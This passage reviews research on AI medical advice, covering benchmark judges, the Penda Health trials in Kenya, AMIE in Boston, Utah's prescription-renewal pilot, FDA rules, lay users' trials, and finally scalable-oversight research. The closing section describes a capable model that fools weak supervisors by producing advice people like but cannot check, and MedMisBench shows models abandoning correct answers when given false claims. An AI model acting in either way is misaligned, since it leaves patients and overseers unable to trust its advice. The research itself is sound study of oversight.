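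These averages also show exceptions to the agreement about the winner. A judge that ranked OpenEvidence first, as the specialists did, would match them on at least the three pairs that include OpenEvidence, giving a tau of zero or more. GPT-5.5 and the jury have negative averages, so each must have ranked another system first on at least one dimension.

This makes GPT-5.2's first place on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study somewhat suspect, because GPT-5.2 was one of the three judges. But it could not outvote the other two, and self-preference does not explain why OpenEvidence came so far behind all three models. The chief medical officer of UpToDate's publisher argued that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance". If that effect were strong, Feng and colleagues' judges should have preferred one another's answers to OpenEvidence's, but they mostly did not.

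LLM judges do better when physicians have already decided what a good answer contains, because finding a recommendation in a text is much easier than deciding which of two treatments is right. Wu and colleagues used an LLM judge to check which actions from a list appeared in each answer. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as the physicians' 0.78 with one another.

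### Two further comparisons

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, avoids one weakness of both June studies because its questions did not come from users of any product under test. It is based on 100 written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so an adviser loses marks for recommending something harmful or leaving out something important.

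In the version released in July 2026, the specialised tools did better. Palmer reports that four of them, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The true error rates may be lower, because the judge often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. When Wu and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for complete answers, the general-purpose models improved and the medical tools got slightly worse, but the medical tools still did better as a group.

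The companies could choose whether to take part, and UpToDate's publisher chose not to. The researchers had shown companies their results from earlier manual tests. OpenEvidence objected when its rival Doximity scored highest, although the four tools' scores were too close to rank. Nadler told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow "re-tests" for AIs with perfect memories.

A Chinese benchmark shows how much the type of question can matter. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items and linked each medical claim in the scoring to a passage in a published source. They also note that a published comment had questioned the *Nature Medicine* study's conclusion because the study's benchmarks were too limited.

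Nearly every system answered nearly every guideline question correctly. When items stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, OpenEvidence came seventh, with 36% of the available points. When items consisted of a laboratory report and the system had to work out what was wrong, it came first, with 45%. The scoring gave points for naming a supporting source, which suits a retrieval tool, and longer answers earned more in the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested for this. Still, OpenEvidence's rank changed this much within a single benchmark, so changing the questions alone can change which system appears better.

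NOHARM also included physicians. Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalists six of the cases each, in random order, some with conventional resources only and some with GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked. The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI but still scored below the leading general-purpose models working alone. Eight language models had drawn up the list of possible actions, so a good idea that only a physician would have had might have earned no credit. But much of the gap arose because the physicians often left GPT-5.4's sound recommendations out of their plans. If they had included all of its recommendations, they would have outscored it.

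## AI advice in real clinics: Kenya, Boston and Utah

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Like the physicians in the NOHARM experiment, its clinicians ignored much of the good advice they got from an AI tool, until their managers coached them to act on its warnings. Researchers have since compared visits with and without the tool in two large studies, the second designed to measure patients' outcomes.

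### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not physicians. As a clinical officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines. Nobody trained the model further for medicine. AI Consult returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinical officer may open or ignore, and red for a serious problem. The clinical officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

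In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which she says she would have missed on any other day. The model could prompt her to look again, but she had to examine the infant herself. A specialist confirmed the defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 clinical officers who had the tool with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had divided the staff of each clinic at random. Afterwards, 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and marked clinically meaningful errors. Korom and colleagues give the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avert one error, which together imply these error rates for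 the main study period:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The physicians saw only the clinical officers' notes, so an officer who asked about a symptom but didn't record the answer could have been marked down for a poor history. AI Consult encouraged fuller notes, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Longer notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions.

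The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 graded the visits, compared with 12.7% when physicians graded them. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinical officers in the AI group may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly, because one had already been checking their notes.

Coaching also contributed. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which chance could explain. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individuals, and showed clinical officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the other group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its alerts. The table therefore shows the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4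 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients' health did not clearly improve. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference, and only about 40% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

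OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees took part in the analysis and writing.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reported a trial at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The people who phoned the patients and the physicians who classified the outcomes did not know which group each patient was in.

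Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If the tool made no difference and treatment failed for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, the combined failure rate would still be 3.8% with the tool and 2.2% without it. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it is still compatible with no effect.

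The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its investigators designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6%, it would have needed about 17,000 patients in each group, or about 26,000 with its own allowance for similarities among patients who see the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a difference in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. Such events occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, far too few to show that the tool is safe or saves lives.

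Care did improve by the experts' standards. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Ranji warned about this gap between process and outcome. The gap is not very surprising in these clinics, where treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients anyway. Some errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, don't prevent the patient from recovering.

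The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the investigators held stock options in Penda.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves outcomes for patients. The trial provides good evidence that a general-purpose model can improve clinical officers' recorded decisions, but it has not shown that patients recover better as a result. It also can't show whether the model is better than a physician, because clinical officers made the decisions in both groups. Testing that would require giving some patients the model's treatment plan without a clinician's changes.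 The trial used GPT-4o, which was well behind the leading models by the time the results appeared, so a newer model might do better.

### How well clinicians filtered the advice

Clinical officers oversaw the AI's advice in these studies, and they sometimes followed bad advice and sometimes ignored good advice. In the trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, the usual mistake must have been to ignore some or all of it.

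The safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed included two deaths in which AI Consult had issued red alerts that might have prevented the harm. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, was in the group whose clinicians could not see the alerts. The other, an infant with low oxygen, came in during the first weeks, when the alerts did not always appear on the screen.

Clinical officers also accepted bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinical officers had to click a button to get advice. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up wholly or partly in the final notes. In 118 records, the tool reduced a risk in the clinical officer's first notes. Follow-up found no patients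 injured by the harmful advice.

Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 responses from this version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. The physicians considered only 37 of the 115 recommendations a major concern. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no major concerns about 8% of the time.

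### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE system takes a patient's history by text chat and then suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier tests with actors as patients, it matched or outperformed primary care physicians, but the physicians also had to use text chat, which they don't usually do. The version tested on real patients runs on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, with detailed instructions for conducting a consultation but no further medical training.

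Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited patients who had booked an urgent care visit at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the emergency records for the o1 experiment. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. A physician watched on a shared screen and could stop the chat if it might lead to harm, if it distressed the patient, or if the patient asked. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript, including AMIE's possible diagnoses, and made all the decisions. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 kept their appointments.

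The supervising physicians never stopped a chat, but they made remarks to three patients. For one, they corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. They asked another about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and clarified for the third when to seek emergency care. A patient using AMIE alone would not have received these remarks, which did not count as safety stops. Even if 100 chats had no problems, the true rate of problems could still be 3%.

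The patients were also relatively low-risk. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would send someone with a heart attack to hospital.

All the patients used AMIE, so the study had no control group to show whether their care would have been better or worse without it. Physicians who were not told the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans and those of the clinicians who saw the same patients. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the physicians rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

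This comparison favoured the clinicians in some ways, since they could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read what AMIE had suggested. But residents and nurse practitioners, rather than fully trained physicians, were due to see 38 of the 100 patients. The blinding was also imperfect. Raters offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct.

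AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first suggestion was correct for 55. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference was a clinician's judgment. If the clinician got the idea from AMIE's list, AMIE was scored against its own suggestion. Its accuracy was still high among the 46 patients with a confirmatory test, though somewhat lower than among the rest. Its confidence didn't help show which diagnoses to trust, because it rose during a chat whether or not the diagnosis was right.

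Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the investigators were its employees.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

The Boston investigators never showed AMIE's treatment plans to patients or their clinicians. Utah has gone further towards letting AI make decisions, though on a much narrower task. In January 2026 it began a 12-month pilot in which a system from the start-up Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system to renew a medicine that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

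The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. Doctronic must also report each month how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often physicians who reviewed them agreed. Patients keep their right to sue, and either the office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time.

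The pilot has three phases, which are meant to reduce physician review as results come in. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. Doctronic must report the system's performance against benchmarks for each phase.

Agreement with physicians is a more sensible measure here than it was for Watson, because the state wants faster routine renewals, not better judgment than a physician's. But a system with a high agreement rate can make dangerous mistakes. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Suppose physicians would refuse 30 of 1,000 renewal requests. A system that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. One that caught 20 of the 30 and made no other mistakes would agree 99% of the time and still renew 10 prescriptions that physicians would have stopped. The state requires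 separate figures for accepted and refused requests, which helps, but the most useful figure would be the percentage of physician-refused requests that the system also refused.

About three months into the pilot, the state's AI office reported that the pilot was still in its first phase and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A practitioner had to approve every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how safe the system would be alone. Doctronic rated the cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, and the pilot has no control group to provide it.

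Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot on 20 April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The following month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by a patient's usual clinic. That record might show, for example, that the patient's kidneys had begun to fail since the original prescription.

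### The American rule on independent review

Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force, including the law on medical devices. Since 2016, that law has exempted some software that helps with medical decisions, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. (The FDA is the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices.)

Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline. It must be intended to support a health care professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", as quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

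The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it will now consider how urgent a decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a professional can really review the advice. The FDA also became more lenient on one point, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. It will not enforce device requirements against software merely because it offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation without alternatives.

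The exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let professionals review its advice, not on how well they review it in practice. Penda's clinical officers could reject any of AI Consult's recommendations, but more than half of the harmful ones still reached their final notes. Professionals may also reject good advice because its basis does not convince them.

The exemption doesn't cover a patient using a model alone because the conditions refer to a health care professional. If a model recommended four injections a day for the woman with diabetes, her physician could compare that advice with the guidelines and with other patients the physician has treated. The woman could read the same explanation and references, but she would have trouble telling whether the model had left out an important trial or misjudged her type of diabetes.

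A chatbot that doesn't qualify for the exemption may still not be a regulated device, because that status depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The maker of a general-purpose model may say that it isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. The woman could then be relying on advice that neither a physician nor the FDA has reviewed.

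## People without medical training using and judging AI medical advice

A patient who consults a model with no clinician involved needs to be able to get good advice from it, which means telling it the relevant facts and noticing what matters in its reply. The woman with diabetes fell short here when she did not mention her arthritic hands. She also needs to be able to recognise bad advice, so that she can decide whether to believe the model when it rates its own judgment above her physician's.

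### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) reports a randomised trial run from the University of Oxford. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms in a written scenario. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected.

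Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on that list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

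| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

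The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. At that ratio, if a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The fall from about 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates what participants lost. The scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, so a long list of conditions had an advantage over a short one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone could easily have named more. The level of care matters more to a patient, and the models alone chose it correctly only 56% of the time, so even someone who always copied the model's choice would often have been wrong.

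The trial compared two ways for the public to get help, and a chatbot was about as useful as a search engine for choosing the level of care. The trial could not have shown that a model was better than the doctors, because the doctors' agreed answers were the standard for judging the results.

### Where the knowledge was lost

On average, the three models identified a relevant condition in 95 of every 100 cases when given the full scenario, and in 69 when given only what a participant typed. Participants included one in fewer than 35 of every 100 final answers. So about 26 cases were lost because the conversation never produced a relevant condition, and at least 34 were lost because the participant's final answer left out one the model had given.

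To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

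The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The scenario described bleeding around the brain, which kills about a third of the people who have it, according to News Decoder's *Does AI know more than your doctor?*

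Bean and colleagues present this pair as a case of similar messages getting opposite advice. That is a little harsh on the model, because the second participant left out the sudden start, which is an important clue. But a terrible headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list, so a dark room was bad advice even without that clue. GPT-4o's reply could also have included a question about how the headache began.

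The largest loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, which suggests that they could barely recognise bad advice.

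Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a piece of information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they were worse at naming conditions. MetaMed's clients likewise could not tell whether its reports were good.

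Bean and colleagues tried testing chatbots on simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, instead of people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, so a company that relied on such a simulation would think its chatbot safer than it is. The simulated patients' success on a scenario also didn't predict how often people would name a relevant condition in it.

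The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well. A model might have a larger advantage on rare ones.

### Newer models and model-led interviews

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the leading ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with models from 2026. A newer model would probably choose the right level of care more often, but it can't use a fact the patient leaves out unless a follow-up question brings it out.

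Most benchmarks don't test whether a model asks questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap, because the tests start with a case that somebody has already described clearly, while patients have to find the words themselves.

The closest thing to a newer test is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Google system of the same name. The researchers offered the system to people with real symptoms through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four drew out more information, mostly by interviewing the user before listing possible diagnoses.

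Breda and colleagues checked the system's lists of possible diagnoses against diagnoses that some participants reported receiving from a clinician. The four versions that interviewed the user were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the version led by the user. A list of five possibilities included the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time when the system used standard medical questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that chance could explain. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an already old model, so the improvement came from the questions rather than a stronger model.

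This is good evidence that a model can make up for some of what users leave out. It isn't evidence about the larger loss in the Oxford trial, because Breda and colleagues scored the system's list and not what participants concluded from it. They also had clinicians read the same conversations and write their own lists. SymptomAI's lists were significantly more accurate, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

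A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured assistant with a plain chatbot built on the same model, among 802 American adults preparing to see a doctor. The structured assistant's conversations fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the plain chatbot. Tan and colleagues leave the question of whether the visits then went better to later studies.

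### How often consumer chatbots are wrong

The more often chatbots give bad medical advice, the more patients need to be able to recognise it. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers in a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". Researchers at Penn State found that chatbots were nearly 76% accurate on everyday health questions. Neither figure shows whether a physician would have done better on the same questions.

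Such figures also depend heavily on how the investigators pose their questions. A study in *Nature Medicine* by Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this percentage represents 33 of 64 responses, all to variants of only four written cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also told the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions.

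Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the original versions of these four cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in several formats:

| Format | Share of answers with too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| A patient's wording, answer by letter | 21% |
| A patient's wording, answer in free text | 50% |

In a separate experiment on an asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Because the answer format can change the results this much, a single error rate for "AI triage" means very little.

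The 50% is still a concern because patients write in their own words and read free text. All the answers in that 50% advised same-day care when the patient should have gone to the emergency department immediately, a smaller mistake than telling someone to stay at home. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. That may be sound advice, but it leaves part of the triage to the patient, who may not do it well.

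### False information in the question

A patient may also tell the model something untrue. For example, the woman with diabetes might paste in the mistaken type 2 diagnosis from her record.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked models 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, each once as written and once with a false statement that supported a wrong answer. Adding the false statements lowered average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models switched to a wrong answer on about half the questions they had first answered correctly.

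The effect depended heavily on the statement's apparent source. Statements presented as the patient's own belief overturned 18.5% of correct answers, compared with 69.5% for those presented as coming from a guideline, discharge note or similar document, and 65.2% for those with no source. The model might well challenge the woman's mistake if she wrote that she thought she had type 2, but it would be more likely to build on the mistake if she pasted it from her record.

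Raising the reasoning setting did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 gave up 36.1% of its correct answers, down from 39.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up 65.0%, up from 61.7%. A search tool cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate on a set of especially hard questions from 81.5% to 16.1%. Warning models that the added information might be false cut failure rates by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues designed each statement to mislead, so ordinary questions should cause fewer failures. Clinicians and other reviewers checked a sample and agreed that the original answer was still correct in only 84.3% of cases. Some of the changed answers may therefore have been reasonable, but too few to explain the whole fall. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* also found that nine leading models could repeat false claims from realistic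 hospital notes and social media posts.

### Telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones

None of these tests of models shows whether a patient would notice the mistake. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied this ability by itself in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Their participants only read and judged finished answers, without having to question a model.

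Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, answer them. Four physicians rated 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. About 100 people then each read ten questions, with answers drawn at random from 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 written by doctors. A separate group of about 100 tried to tell the doctors' answers from the AI answers and were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

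| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| How well readers understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Worryingly, readers were about as willing to act on an inaccurate AI answer as on an accurate one or a doctor's, and the differences were not statistically significant.

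Readers' judgments of validity did very little to filter out inaccurate answers. Suppose someone sees AI answers in the proportions the physicians found, 56% accurate and 44% inaccurate, and keeps only those that seem valid to her. She keeps 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, so the share of accurate answers rises from 56% to just 58%. Her rejections are more informative, because about two-thirds of the answers she rejects are inaccurate, but she rejects fewer than one in ten.

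Two features of the study weaken the case that people will believe anything. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some answers labelled inaccurate may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison. Some contained typing errors and broken sentences, and other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and GPT-3. The participants' failure to tell good AI answers from bad ones was clearly a mistake, but their preference for AI answers over the doctors' may not have been.

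Readers probably relied on clarity, since they found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors'. Length can't explain their preference, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. When newer models are wrong, they write at least as fluently as older ones did, so clarity is probably no better a guide to accuracy now.

Readers guessing the source of an answer were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. But participants in the Oxford trial tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right level of care, so people may have some sense of when they are right about what to do, even if they lack it when guessing who wrote a text.

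In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the label made no detectable difference to their trust in inaccurate ones. Physicians also rated AI answers lower when they knew an AI had written them.

Neither this study nor the Oxford trial tested whether citations sway lay readers. Citations might, since even specialist physicians rated OpenEvidence further ahead on accuracy when they could see its references. A reference helps a patient only if she opens it and can tell whether it supports the claim.

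Many people don't check the medical advice they get from AI. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About a fifth of the 63 had checked a chatbot's answers against another source, and nearly half had followed its advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users seem to have been wary of chatbots but to have done little to find out whether they should be. Checking takes effort, and a patient reading a single answer alone has little to check it against, so some researchers have tried giving non-experts structured help, such as a second AI system that argues the other side.

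## Experiments in supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor

People who train a model on subjects they don't know have much the same difficulty as a patient reading its advice. They can reward answers that look good to them, but the model may be capable of better answers that they would not recognise. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) used health advice as its main example. Ajeya Cotra, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was writing about GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. When someone described an illness, GPT-3 tended to reply as a random internet user might. But its training text also contained a great deal about symptoms and remedies, so Cotra thought it could potentially give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. She asked how people who know less than the model could get its best health advice,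 and how they could tell that they had.

A program that plays the board game Go doesn't raise this problem, because each game ends in a win or a loss. Its developers can use those results to train it to play moves that no expert would have recommended. Medical advice can't be scored this way, at least not when a patient has to decide.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed studying the problem while a model still knows more than some people and less than others, a method known as sandwiching. In a medical version, people without medical training would question the model, or train it further, until they were satisfied with its advice. Physicians would then grade the result. Under the rules described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the non-experts may not consult a clinician or the medical literature before the physicians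 grade the result.

The experts have to stay out until the end because the experiment simulates a time when nobody knows more than the model. If physicians corrected the non-experts along the way, a good result would show only that physicians can supervise a model. One early reader of the proposal worried that training GPT-3 on a large collection of expert medical advice would be an easy solution. That might well produce a useful product, but nobody would learn from it how to supervise a model on questions that experts can't answer. Saving the experts for the end also exposes wrong answers that the non-experts were sure were right.

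Cotra suggested several ways to help the non-experts. Other models could explain technical terms or summarise papers, the model itself could explain its answers in simpler terms, and many people could each take a small part of the problem. She also considered what to do once a model is better than every expert and nobody is left to grade it. Researchers could give the same aids to experts and non-experts and see whether the two groups ended up with similar models, since good aids should make the supervisor's expertise matter less. They could also wait and see how things turned out. Medicine may soon need both ideas, because physicians may not be able to reliably grade a model that outscores them.

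### Objections to the proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on Cotra's draft. Yudkowsky's main concern was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was doing internally. It clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody could locate that knowledge or make the model apply it. He had more hope for research into a model's internals than for methods that treat the model as a black box and try to improve it with feedback. Cotra was also interested in such research and revised her draft to leave room for it, but she doubted that the existing tools would still work when a model used concepts that people don't understand.

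Yudkowsky did see a use for sandwiching, because people who are hard to fool can check whether a method has protected people who are easy to fool. But he warned against assuming that the method would keep working on more capable models. It might have worked only because the model could not yet predict in detail how people would react, or because its developers had not trained it very hard to please people. A patient who can catch an ordinary mistake may have no defence against a model that is very good at producing advice patients like.

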